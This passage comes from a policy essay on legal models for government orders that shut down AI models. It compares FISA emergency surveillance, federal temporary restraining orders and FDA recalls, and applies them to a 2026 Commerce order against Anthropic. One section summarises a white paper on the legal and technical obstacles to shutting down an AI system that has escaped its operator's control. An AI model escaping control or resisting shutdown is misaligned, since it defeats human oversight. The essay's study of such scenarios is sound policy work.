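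Several New York employees moved to a new unit at FBI headquarters in 2003 and brought the practice with them. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told a House subcommittee that most of the unit's letters stated that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas. His office, the department's internal watchdog, found that in most cases the FBI hadn't, and that many of the letters involved no emergency.

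Fine's first report, in March 2007, counted at least 739 exigent letters. His fuller investigation, published in January 2010, found that the headquarters unit had issued at least 722 between March 2003 and November 2006, seeking records on more than 2,000 phone numbers. Staff from three phone companies worked in the unit's offices and sometimes wrote the letters for agents to sign. Agents also requested records on at least 3,500 numbers without a letter, by email, in person or on sticky notes.

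The use of informal requests clearly expanded to weaker cases, with agents using them to look for fugitives and for the sources of leaks to the press. In one leak investigation, they used an exigent letter to get reporters' phone records, which stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but did not stop them. In 2006, after Fine's office began asking questions, the bureau issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records it already held. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain records without going to court, but it cannot legally issue one retroactively. It did not disclose in any of the 11 that it already had the records. The bureau ended the practice after the March 2007 report and eventually deleted records for nearly 20 percent of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

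With both exigent letters and emergency FISA approvals, the government made much the same promise that legal process would follow. With the letters, nobody outside the FBI was waiting for it. The bureau had no deadline, and it kept the records whether or not a subpoena arrived. Fine acknowledged that the FBI used some of the letters to assess very serious terrorist threats. But the law already let phone companies hand over records voluntarily in certain emergencies, and the FBI used the letters, which were easier, instead of this fast and lawful option.

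The 2007 report also shows the risk of relying on officials to report their own mistakes. FBI field offices had reported 26 possible violations among more than 143,000 requests under national security letters from 2003 to 2005. Fine's staff found nearly as many in a sample of 77 files, and the FBI had reported none of those.

### A court that hears one side

The FISA court has a reputation for approving nearly everything, and its record on final applications fits. In 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved surveillance in all of them, with changes to eight.

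But the government normally has to submit a proposed version at least seven days before it wants a decision, and it often rewrites or withdraws the application after the court raises concerns. The Justice Department also reports the courts' own count, which is based on those proposed versions. Of 257 in 2025, 157 were approved as proposed, 82 were changed, 15 were denied in part and three were denied outright, so 39 percent did not go through as first written.

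The second count is good evidence that the judges read applications critically, but not that the facts in them are true, because nobody taking part in the review has an interest in disputing those facts. An emergency application may also get less of this back-and-forth, since the government has only seven days to write it and get it approved.

In December 2019 a later Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, found 17 significant errors and omissions in four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI had not told the court, for instance, that Page had earlier been an approved contact of another US agency. The court had approved all four applications, but the Justice Department later conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two.

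Horowitz then checked a sample of 29 other applications. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, with an average of about 20 each. After its own review, the department said that only two of the errors were material and that neither invalidated an approval. If that is right, the Page case was unusually bad and the routine problem was carelessness. But the Page applications went through the ordinary procedure, so an emergency deadline can't explain their errors.

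Congress has tried to supply some of the missing opposition. Since 2015, the court has been able to appoint an outside lawyer or technical expert, called an *amicus curiae* (friend of the court), to argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology. Judges are supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find it inappropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must include the name of each person appointed and the number of times judges found an appointment inappropriate.

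An outside lawyer of this kind doesn't represent the target and can't ask the target whether the FBI's account is true. The Page errors were mostly factual, so the court might not have brought in anyone under the 2015 rule to look for them.

A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, deals with facts more directly. ODNI lists its main changes. Every application must now include a certification that it is accurate and complete, along with information known to the applicant that might clear the target. Court-appointed lawyers must review applications for electronic surveillance. The same judge must generally handle every extension of surveillance against an American, which makes it easier to notice when the government's account has changed. Employees who intentionally mislead the court face mandatory discipline. These rules are sensible, but they mostly rely on the government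 to disclose the weaknesses in its own applications.

### What an AI shutdown law could borrow

Anthropic received Commerce's letter at 5:21 pm on June 12. Under a rule like section 1805(e), Commerce would have told a judge that evening, and the order would have lapsed at 5:21 pm on June 19 unless a judge had approved it. Legion LegalTech did not sue until June 23. Commerce would also have needed enough evidence to meet the ordinary standard for restricting a model. Congress would first have to write that standard, because FISA's emergency power changes only the timing of a judge's review.

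Review of an AI shutdown order need not be as secret as FISA review. The developer has to carry out the order, and its customers notice almost immediately, so the main reason for hearing only the government doesn't apply. Anthropic could have argued to a judge within days that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that were already known, and the judge could have asked Commerce to respond. Some evidence might still be secret, such as how an intelligence agency knows who is misusing a model. An outside lawyer with a security clearance could then help, at least by asking the developer technical questions that don't reveal the source.

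Automatic lapse is riskier for a shutdown order than for a wiretap, where the government loses a source of information. If a shutdown order lapses, a model that may be dangerous can go back into service, perhaps only because the judge needed two more days to understand the tests. A legislature could let the judge extend the order briefly, with written reasons, if the government had filed on time. The government would still have a reason to file on time, and the public would not bear the risk of a slow court, although the developer would lose more sales with each extension.

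FISA's limits on using information have no direct equivalent for AI shutdowns, because a judge can exclude a recording but cannot give customers back the days they lost. One substitute is to pay the developer for a wrongful shutdown. Another is to take back some of what the government gained from the order. While the June order was in force, Anthropic added safeguards and promised further cooperation before it got its models back. A law could release a developer from such promises if a judge refused to approve the order, and the developer could still keep any safeguard that proved useful.

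Review would have to continue even if the government lifted the order before the review ended, just as FISA restricts the use of information from surveillance that ended early. Otherwise officials could shut a model down, obtain concessions and withdraw the order before anyone ruled on it.

A strict procedure for formal orders also gives officials a reason to ask informally, as the FBI did with its sticky notes. A developer has more reason to object than the phone companies had, because it loses revenue when it agrees to restrict a model. Yet OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A rule like one in FISA might help. FISA protects a company from lawsuits over its assistance if it acted on a court order or on a request for emergency assistance under the law. If an AI statute protected developers from their customers' claims only when they were obeying a formal order,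 their lawyers would have a strong reason to insist on one.

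## Temporary restraining orders

A temporary restraining order is a judge's command to do something, or more often to stop doing it, for a few days until the court can hold a fuller hearing. A government that wants one has to persuade a judge before it acts, whereas FISA's emergency power lets the Attorney General act first. The judge may hear only the government's side. If Commerce had needed a restraining order on June 12, a judge would have seen sworn evidence before Anthropic lost any customers.

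### What the applicant must show

Under Rule 65(b) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side only if specific sworn facts, in an affidavit or a verified complaint, clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can respond. Irreparable injury is, roughly, harm that a later payment cannot remedy. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to notify the other side and the reasons for not requiring notice.

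The judge's order must also state the date and hour it was issued, describe the injury, and explain why the injury is irreparable and why the other side had no notice. It goes promptly into the court's records.

A restraining order issued without notice expires at a time the judge sets, at most 14 days after it is issued. The judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause, and must record the reasons. A longer extension needs the consent of the party the order binds. The court must schedule a hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of almost all its other business, on whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which can last until the lawsuit ends. If the applicant doesn't go ahead with its case at that hearing, the court must dissolve the restraining order. The other side can also ask the judge to dissolve or change the order sooner, on two days' notice or less if the judge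 allows.

To decide whether to grant temporary relief at all, federal courts use a four-part test from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The applicant must show that:

1. it is likely to win the lawsuit;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favors it;
4. the order is in the public interest.

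*Winter* concerned a preliminary injunction, but trial judges generally apply the same test to restraining orders. Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, which they said harmed whales and other marine mammals. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal, according to the summary of *Winter*. The appeals court had thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough for an injunction. The Supreme Court said this was "too lenient" and that the harm must be likely (quoted by Brown and Fazio in *Ecology Law Quarterly*). The Navy won, largely because the justices accepted its officers' judgment about the importance of realistic training.

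This test would stop many weak cases against AI models. Evidence that somebody could use a model to attack a hospital shows only a possibility, so the government would need something closer to evidence that an attacker has access to the model and is preparing to use it. The government would also have to answer Anthropic's argument that an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5. But the Navy's victory suggests that a judge might trust a senior intelligence official's affidavit more than its evidence justifies.

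Rule 65(c) requires most applicants to give security, usually a bond, to pay the costs and damages of a party found to have been wrongly restrained. The judge sets the amount. A company that asks a court to shut down a competitor's model therefore risks its own money. The United States and its agencies are exempt, so a developer that defeats the Justice Department has no bond to collect. The exemption doesn't mention the states, but judges can waive the bond for them. In a 2025 dispute over education grants, a federal judge issued a restraining order for eight states without requiring one.

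### Orders issued after hearing one side

Congress first restricted one-sided restraining orders in the Clayton Act of 1914, after what a House report called "ill-considered injunctions without notice". A Maryland case shows how much such an order can do in a single day.

On the evening of August 6, 1966, a white supremacist group, the National States Rights Party, held a rally near the courthouse in Princess Anne. The speeches were militantly racist, the crowd grew to about 150, and the state sent in about 60 police officers. The speakers announced another rally for the next night. On August 7, local officials obtained a ten-day court order barring the group from holding rallies that would "disturb and endanger" the county's citizens. They did not try to contact the group, whose members were still in the area. Some of them received the order at 6:10 that evening, and the rally did not take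 place.

In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court set aside a temporary restraining order against a rally because officials had shown no reason for excluding the organizers from the proceedings. That was enough to invalidate the order because First Amendment rights were at stake. The Court did not decide whether the danger of a riot could have justified stopping the rally. It thought a judge's involvement was worth much less when only one side took part, because the facts were hard to establish and nobody disputed the officials' version. It also thought a judge needed both sides to write a narrow order. Maryland's rules let the organizers ask for a hearing on two days' notice, but a hearing on August 9 would have come two days after the planned rally.

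A developer could rely on *Carroll* directly only if a court treated a model's replies as protected speech, but its reasoning about evidence and scope applies more widely. A judge who hears only from the government has no easy way to learn that a developer can't sort its users by nationality, or that the developer could disable one capability and keep the rest running.

The ten-day order had expired more than two years before the Supreme Court ruled. The justices decided the case anyway, because local officials were still relying on a Maryland appeals court's approval of the order when the group sought permission for new rallies. They cited an older decision about short orders that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review." A developer could make the same argument after the government lifts a shutdown order, if the developer could show that it might well face another one.

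It would have to obey the first order in the meantime. *Carroll* also cites *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), in which civil rights demonstrators had defied an injunction by marching. The Supreme Court did not let them defend against contempt charges by arguing that the injunction was unconstitutional, because they had not challenged it in court before they marched.

### Orders that outlast their limit

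On May 15, 1970, two food companies asked a California court to stop a strike by a local branch of the Teamsters union. The union's lawyer got a phone call, received the papers and argued at a hearing, all on the same day. The judge then issued a restraining order. The union moved the case to federal court, where a judge refused on June 4 to dissolve the order. The strike stopped but resumed on November 30. The federal judge held the union in contempt and fined it $200,000, most of it payable only if the strike continued.

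In *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the union had not violated the temporary restraining order because it had already expired. The limit at the time was ten days, so the order ended on May 30. The judge's refusal to end it early did not extend it. The hearing on May 15 did not turn it into a preliminary injunction, because the union had had no time to prepare. The companies, not the union, had the burden of proof on whether a longer order was justified. The Court wrote that an order issued after hearing only one side should last "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer".

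*Granny Goose* protects a party when the order against it has quietly expired. *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), which the Supreme Court decided two weeks earlier, concerned a judge who openly extended an order. Murray, a probationary federal employee, had sued to delay her dismissal, and the judge temporarily blocked it on May 28, 1971. At a hearing on June 4, the judge wanted to question a witness who was on vacation and continued the order "until he shows up". Parties normally cannot appeal a restraining order because it ends so soon. The Supreme Court held that this one had become a preliminary injunction by running past the time limit for restraining orders, so the government could appeal.

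Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented in *Sampson v. Murray*. He thought a higher court had nothing to review because the trial judge had made no findings of fact, and the government could have asked that judge to dissolve the order. His approach would have sent the parties back to the judge who knew the case, while the majority let them appeal if the judge left a temporary order in place too long. The majority's approach is probably more useful to a developer that is losing customers every day.

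The Supreme Court went further in the education case. On March 6, 2025, eight states sued over the Department of Education's cancellation of more than 100 teacher-training grants. On March 10, after a two-hour hearing, a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the department to keep paying for 14 days, and later extended the order to April 7. The justices suspended the order by five votes to four on April 4, while it was still within the time limit, in *Department of Education v. California* (2025). The majority treated it as an appealable injunction because it had "many of the hallmarks" of one. They also thought the trial judge probably lacked the power to order the payments and that the government was unlikely to get the money back.

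Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in dissent that the order had three days left and that the trial judge had already held the preliminary injunction hearing. That February, by contrast, the Court had put off acting on a government request to lift another restraining order. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025) dissented from that delay because he thought the government could already appeal.

A developer could use the majority's reasoning, because a 14-day shutdown also costs money that the developer may never recover, particularly when the government has posted no bond. *Appealing Temporary Restraining Orders*, by Lindley, Bronson and White, points out that the federal statute allows appeals from orders concerning injunctions and contains no exception for temporary ones, which would give the developer a simpler argument. Until the courts settle the question, a developer can't count on an appeal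 before the 14 days are up.

### A shutdown request with dates

Suppose the FBI learns on Monday, March 1, 2027, that a criminal group is using a hosted model to break into hospital networks, and that the developer's attempts to block the group have failed. That afternoon, government lawyers ask a federal court to halt the model.

An FBI agent's affidavit would have to name the hospitals, date the break-ins, explain what links them to the model, and show that more attacks are likely within days. An engineer could swear that the group would struggle to do the same with other models, and explain why new accounts keep getting past the developer's blocks. Without the engineer's affidavit, a judge might reasonably order the developer to disable only the model's hacking abilities. The government's lawyer would certify that she called the developer's legal department twice and got no answer.

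The judge signs the order at 6 pm on Monday. On Tuesday morning the developer gives notice that it wants the order dissolved, so it can get a hearing by Thursday, March 4, or sooner if the judge agrees. The judge schedules the hearing on a preliminary injunction for Tuesday, March 9. At that hearing, the government has to prove its case from the beginning, and the developer can question the agent and the engineer.

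If the judge hasn't decided by 6 pm on Monday, March 15, the order expires. The judge could extend it to March 29 for good cause. After that, the model can stay offline only if the developer consents or the judge issues a preliminary injunction with written findings.

Under the same limits, an order issued on June 12, 2026, could have lasted until June 26, or until July 10 with an extension. Rule 65 would have allowed a shutdown as long as the one Anthropic went through. But the government would have had to face Anthropic's lawyers at a hearing and give a judge a good reason to extend the order past June 26.

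### Finding a law to sue under

Rule 65 does not create a right to sue, so the government needs a claim under some other law. In the Fifth Circuit case *United States v. John Q. Wood* (1961), the government used the Civil Rights Act of 1957 to seek an order stopping Mississippi officials from prosecuting John Hardy, a Black man. It argued that the prosecution would intimidate other Black residents who wanted to register to vote.

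The federal laws most readily available for use against an AI model were written for other problems. Section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC could argue that selling access to a model with known, unrepaired flaws meets this definition, though the benefits to millions of ordinary users would weaken that argument. Section 13(b) requires notice to the company before a court issues a restraining order. It also lets the court weigh the hardships and the FTC's chance of winning without separately finding irreparable harm, so a weak case might have a better chance under this law than under *Winter*.

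Another law, 18 U.S.C. 1345, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop certain federal frauds. It fits a service built for scammers, or a developer that lies to its customers, much better than a developer whose model other people misuse. A state attorney general could try public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers the community. In each case the government would be asking a judge, on the first evening, to extend a familiar law to a new kind of case. That might make it harder to meet the first part of the *Winter* test, which requires the applicant to show that it is likely to win.

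In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper published in October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues studied the harder case of an AI system that has escaped the control of the company running it. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough. If the companies involved refuse to act, "the realistic route to a shutdown runs through the courts". A court order could compel an unwilling data center operator to act, but it would take time. Making internet companies disconnect the system would mean reaching many separate firms, under legal powers they call "ill-suited, untested, or both". Officials might also lose time disagreeing over whether the system was out of control, and technical obstacles could prevent a shutdown even after a judge signed an order.

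In the paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data center. The developer has no control over the adapted system, so an order against the developer would achieve nothing. A restraining order binds the parties to the lawsuit, their agents and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey. Officials would need to identify the firm, and perhaps the data center, before they could ask for a useful order, so much of the legal delay could come before anyone reaches a judge. This delay is less likely with a hosted model, because everyone knows which company runs it.

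Colgan and his coauthors deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. They suggest that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. In a more ordinary emergency, companies and officials will want to know that an order is lawful before they act on it, and a judge's signature can reassure them.

### A judge on the telephone

Courts can issue restraining orders quickly. The Teamsters order took one day, including a hearing with both sides, and the officials in Princess Anne got theirs between rallies on consecutive evenings. The education order took four days, including a weekend. Many federal courts keep a judge on duty for emergencies outside working hours, and federal criminal rules let magistrate judges approve search warrants by telephone. Congress could require the same kind of approval before a shutdown order takes effect.

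The developer could join the call. In *Emery Air Freight Corp. v. Local Union 295* (1971), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disapproved of restraining orders issued without even a telephone call to the other side. It allowed exceptions in 1979, in a case brought by the luggage maker Vuitton, which feared that sellers of counterfeit bags would get rid of them if warned. A developer with a public service and thousands of customers has much less opportunity to hide its conduct. On a call on June 12, the judge could have asked Anthropic whether a list of approved customers would work better than a ban on foreigners.

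Judges worry about deciding in a hurry. Dissenting in the education case, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the risk of error grows when a court has thin written arguments and "scarce time for reflection". *Emergency-Docket Experiments*, in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, adds that the justices often can't rely on careful reasoning from lower courts, which may also have had only days. A judge woken at midnight by a warning about hospitals is likely to sign. But waiting for a full trial would be far worse. Lawfare cites a count of 105 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, many of them stuck for years, and the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in 2023, has more than 1,300 docket entries. On the first night, the decision falls to either a hurried judge or a hurried official, and the official has more to fear from a disaster than from a needless shutdown.

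Judges' lack of technical knowledge is a more serious problem. A judge can't work out in an evening whether a jailbreak unlocks a dangerous ability or a trivial one. But several of the most useful questions require no expertise. The judge can ask whether anyone has asked the developer to fix the flaw and how it replied, who tested the model and whether that person will swear to the results, and what the government expects to happen before next week. In the Fable 5 dispute, a judge on a call with both sides could probably have found out in minutes whether the developer had been asked for a fix. Whether other models can do the same thing is harder to determine, and the judge could leave that question for a hearing with an independent expert.

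Early approval can also do harm if later judges treat it as proof that the order was justified. *Granny Goose* suggests that, to prevent this, the government should have to prove its case again at the full hearing, where the judge should give no weight to the approval it got by telephone.

There would have to be an exception for an attack already under way when no judge can be reached in time. An official could then act alone and have a few hours to find a judge, much as the Attorney General has seven days under FISA. The June order would not have qualified because officials spent about a day preparing it, including most of a working Friday.

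## FDA recalls, detentions and emergency suspensions

The FDA can stop sales of contaminated cheese or a faulty ventilator without a judge's approval. Congress controls most of this power by dividing it into stages. For food, the FDA must give the company a chance to act voluntarily before ordering it to stop sales, and must offer a hearing before ordering a recall.

Most recalls happen without an order. The Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit for Congress, counted 3,934 recalls of medical devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. In 3,788 cases, the manufacturer had found the problem itself. In another 145, the manufacturer recalled the device after the FDA told it that the device broke the law. The FDA formally requested a recall only once, over diagnostic devices sold without its approval. It sent that company a warning letter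 in November 2022, and the recall began in August 2023. A recall can therefore count as voluntary even if the company starts it months after an FDA warning.

### Ordering a food recall

Until 2011, the FDA generally had to either persuade a company to recall contaminated food or get a court order. The Food Safety Modernization Act, signed that January, let the agency order a recall itself (21 U.S.C. § 350l).

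The trigger has two parts. The FDA must find a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated (roughly, contaminated or otherwise unfit for sale) or breaks the rules on allergen labels. It must also find a reasonable probability that the food will cause serious harm to health, or death, in people or animals. An exaggerated sales booklet, which was enough for the Nutrilite seizures, would not meet this test. The FDA then has to go through four steps:

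1. It gives the company a chance to stop distribution and recall the food, and can set a time limit.
2. If the company doesn't act in time, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately and to tell everyone else in the supply chain to stop. The FDA can confine the order to certain areas or markets if that wouldn't endanger the public.
3. It offers the company an informal hearing, to take place within two days of the order.
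4. It then turns the order into a recall, with a timetable and progress reports, or cancels or relaxes it.

Only the Commissioner, who heads the FDA, can order or cancel a recall. The law doesn't clearly reserve the earlier stop order for the Commissioner, so a more junior official may be able to issue it.

The hearing is quick but gives the company limited protection. The FDA holds it, so the agency reviews its own decision. The law sets no expiry date for the stop order and does not make it lapse if the FDA misses the two-day deadline. The hearing also puts the company on the defensive by having it address why the food should *not* be recalled. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority*, which covers a similar power over cosmetics, allows ten days for the hearing but has it address a fairer question, whether adequate evidence exists to justify the order.

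Congress had considered a faster route for emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* (2010), a bill that passed the House in 2009 would normally have required the FDA to offer a hearing before a stop order, but the agency could have skipped that step if it had "credible evidence" of an imminent threat of serious harm. Under the 2011 law, the FDA always invites the company to act first and offers a hearing only after the stop order.

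Each year the government must tell Congress how many companies the FDA formally invited to recall a food, how many refused, and how many recall orders the FDA issued. It must also describe any case in which no test had confirmed that the food was adulterated. This draws attention to the orders with the weakest laboratory evidence, which are the most likely to be mistaken.

### Medical devices and drugs

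The FDA's power to order recalls of medical devices dates from 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm to health or death, it orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The FDA must offer a hearing within ten days, after which it can expand the order into a recall. The agency's own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also let the company consult the agency before the stop order. They count only working days, so the ten days can last two weeks.

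The device law says the government "shall" issue a stop order once it makes the necessary finding, whereas the food law says "may". The difference has had little effect, because the FDA decides whether to make the finding. GAO reports that the agency has forced only four device recalls, the last in 1992. They covered a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

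The FDA must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, and withdrawing that approval normally requires a hearing first. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(e), the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The manufacturer gets prompt notice and an expedited hearing afterwards, but is not first asked to act itself. The Secretary, whose department includes the FDA, cannot delegate this decision even to the FDA Commissioner, so Congress placed the power with the fewest procedural steps in the hands of a more senior official.

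### Detaining food on suspicion

A detention order keeps food where it is while the FDA prepares a court case. Under 21 U.S.C. 334(h), an FDA officer who finds suspect food during an inspection can order its detention with approval from a district director or a more senior official. The order lasts up to 20 days, or up to 30 if the FDA needs more time to go to court.

The owner can appeal to the FDA, which must offer an informal hearing and then confirm or end the detention within five days. If the FDA misses that deadline, the detention ends automatically. This default favors the owner, unlike the one in the recall law, but the five days begin only when the owner appeals. Fresh fish would spoil before a 20-day detention expired, so an early appeal helps its owner much more than the time limit does.

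In 2002, when fear of terrorist attacks on the food supply was high, Congress gave the FDA the power to detain food. An officer needed credible evidence or information that the food threatened death or serious harm to health. Under the 2011 food safety law, an officer needs only reason to believe that the food is adulterated or misbranded. The change lowered the amount of evidence an officer needs and dropped the requirement of serious danger, so an officer can now detain safe canned peaches over a misleading label.

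The case for the lower trigger is that a truck can leave before a laboratory finishes a salmonella test, and that a short detention does less damage than a recall, which tells customers that a product is unsafe. But Congress could have required less evidence and kept the requirement of danger. It is also hard to tell whether inspectors used the looser rule to detain food more often after 2011 or in weaker cases, because the annual report to Congress on recalls doesn't have to count detentions.

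### The phenformin suspension

Phenformin was a pill that controlled blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. Some patients who took it developed lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of them. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market.

On April 22, 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, asked Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, to suspend phenformin as an imminent hazard. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on May 6 and held a public hearing on the request a week later, where manufacturers and doctors gave their views. Califano ordered the suspension on July 25, the first time a Secretary had used the power.

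The FDA's drug bureau estimated that phenformin killed 0.125 to 2 of every 1,000 users a year, 5 to 80 times the rate for other widely used drugs that sometimes kill patients who take them properly. The bureau expected 4 to 60 deaths a month. In his order, Califano estimated that ordinary proceedings would take 6 to 12 months, during which 10 to 700 people could die. He also cited the end of phenformin sales in Norway and Canada.

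Califano gave manufacturers 90 days to end general sales of the drug and arranged a limited supply for the few patients for whom its benefits outweighed its risks.

Seven doctors and six patients sued on August 29. They argued that Congress had meant the power for a crisis, and that a danger the FDA had known about for so long wasn't one. They had some support in a Senate report, which said the Secretary should use the power "only in the exceptional case of an emergency". In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to block the suspension on October 21, two days before general sales were due to end.

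Judge Corcoran thought a hazard could be imminent without being a crisis. It was enough that serious harm was substantially likely before ordinary proceedings could finish. He accepted the five things Califano had considered:

1. how severe the harm could be during ordinary proceedings;
2. how likely it was;
3. the risk to patients of losing the drug suddenly;
4. the likelihood that ordinary proceedings would end in withdrawal anyway;
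5. whether anything else could protect the public.

These are sensible criteria, especially the third, which requires the official to consider the harm the order itself will do. But under the judge's definition, the slower an agency's ordinary proceedings are, the more hazards count as imminent. A government with no ordinary procedure for restricting AI models could describe almost any serious risk from them as an emergency.

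The judge also deferred heavily to the Secretary. The plaintiffs had to show that the decision was probably arbitrary, and disagreement among respectable scientists was not enough to show that. The Secretary could also act on one drug first, even if others might be equally dangerous. That part of the ruling would hurt a developer in Anthropic's position, whose main argument was that rival models could do the same things. The developer could answer that diabetics who stopped taking phenformin no longer faced its risk, whereas an attacker who loses one model can switch to another.

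But the judge refused to end the case in the government's favor because the two sides disagreed about important facts. He noted that the suspension might still be arbitrary if the plaintiffs could show that the FDA's estimates had no foundation.

The suspension was slow for an emergency measure, taking six months from the consumer group's request to the end of general sales. The judge expected the ordinary proceedings to produce a final order around late 1977, so the suspension may have removed the drug only a month or two sooner than those proceedings would have. If the FDA's estimates were right, it probably still saved lives.

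### Pet treats, a supplement and kratom

The FDA first used the 2011 food recall power on February 13, 2013, against Kasel Associates Industries, whose pet treats contained salmonella. Kasel had voluntarily recalled other products several months earlier, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Reports Only One Use of Mandatory Recall Authority To Date* (2014). The FDA formally invited Kasel to recall the treats, and the company did so without an order.

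In 2013 health officials investigated an outbreak of nonviral hepatitis (liver inflammation) that began in Hawaii. The FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015) counts 97 patients, 72 of whom reported using the dietary supplement OxyElite Pro. At least 47 people went to the hospital, at least three received liver transplants and one died.

On October 11, the FDA warned the manufacturer, USPlabs, that the supplement was adulterated because the company had not shown that a new ingredient, aegeline, was reasonably expected to be safe. On November 6, it sent a letter formally inviting the company to recall it. The letter described the medical records of 46 patients, 27 of whom had taken OxyElite Pro before falling ill. Seventeen of the 27 said they had taken no other supplement. USPlabs began a recall three days later and extended it to another flavor on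 November 19.

The FDA relied on a pattern among patients, without a laboratory test to prove how the supplement damaged the liver. It also relied on a law that made USPlabs responsible for showing that a new ingredient was safe. Federal law puts no such general duty on AI developers, so a government would have to base its whole case against a model on evidence of danger.

In 2018, Triangle Pharmanaturals of Las Vegas became the first company to force the FDA to order a food recall. Triangle sold powdered kratom, a plant from Southeast Asia that acts on the same brain receptors as morphine. The FDA was investigating salmonella infections in several states among people who had used kratom. Oregon health officials found salmonella in two samples of Triangle's products that they collected at a shop, and the FDA found it in four samples of its own. Triangle refused to show investigators its records,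 and its employees would not discuss the findings.

The FDA sent a formal invitation on Friday, March 30, and ordered Triangle to stop distribution the next day. Triangle did not ask for a hearing in time, and Commissioner Scott Gottlieb issued the recall at 2:30 pm Eastern time on Monday, April 2. The FDA's *Amended Order* (2018) gave Triangle 24 hours to notify its customers and publish a press release, and required weekly progress reports. *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order* (Kaur and Ellison, 2018) explains that a company that disobeys such an order can face civil penalties. Triangle carried out the recall and stopped making and distributing the products.

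The evidence of contamination was strong, but the procedure was hard on Triangle. Its entire window to request a hearing fell on Easter weekend. The order covered all of its powdered kratom, not just the varieties that had tested positive. By April 13, the FDA's list had grown from three products to 26, under seven brand names. At the time of the order, the salmonella strains in Triangle's products did not match the outbreak. Still, the FDA could hardly have identified the safe bottles without the company's records.

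Gottlieb had expressed the FDA's serious concerns about all kratom products, which could have made the order look like a pretext. He addressed this by keeping those concerns separate from the order, which was about salmonella. Anyone who doubted the order's basis could test the same products for salmonella. Anthropic's supporters had no similar way to check whether the June order was about a jailbreak or about the company's earlier disputes with the government.

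### Why forced recalls are rare

Legal limits on the FDA may help explain why it has issued so few orders. The agency needs evidence of serious danger, must invite the company to act first, and must involve its Commissioner in any order to recall food. Compulsory recalls also take a lot of work. Officials told GAO that the procedure for devices was too demanding to be a convenient way to settle disagreements with manufacturers over how to carry out a recall.

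Another explanation is that companies give in before the FDA has to issue an order. David Acheson, a food safety consultant, pointed out in Food Business News' *FDA orders first ever mandatory recall* that a company that refuses will have to do the recall anyway, possibly at a much higher cost. If this is the main reason, the lack of orders is less reassuring, because the FDA could be making weak threats that nobody ever reviews.

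The device figures suggest that direct pressure plays a small part in most recalls. The FDA identified the problem or requested the recall in only 146 of the 3,934 device recalls. Manufacturers have other reasons to act, since patients can sue a company that hid a defect and hospitals can buy from someone else. Direct pressure fits the food cases better. USPlabs did not recall OxyElite Pro in the 26 days after its warning letter, but recalled it three days after the formal invitation to do so.

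A 2026 dispute over cheese shows how reluctant the FDA can be to send that invitation. In March the agency asked Raw Farm, a California dairy, to recall its unpasteurized cheddar because of an *E. coli* outbreak. The outbreak made nine people ill, more than half of them children under five. Seven of the eight people health officials interviewed named Raw Farm's milk or cheese, and the eighth had drunk raw milk of an unknown brand. Genetic tests suggested that all the patients were infected by the same source.

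Raw Farm at first refused to recall its cheese. No sample of the cheese had tested positive, and the company's founder told Food Safety Magazine that it had 14,000 negative results of its own (*Raw Farm Recalls Unpasteurized Cheese While Denying Link to E. coli Outbreak*, 2026). The company recalled the cheese "under protest" on April 2, after a delay that Food Safety News put at 21 days (*Raw Farm recalls cheese linked to E. coli outbreak*, 2026). Members of Congress later asked why the FDA had never used its power to order a recall.

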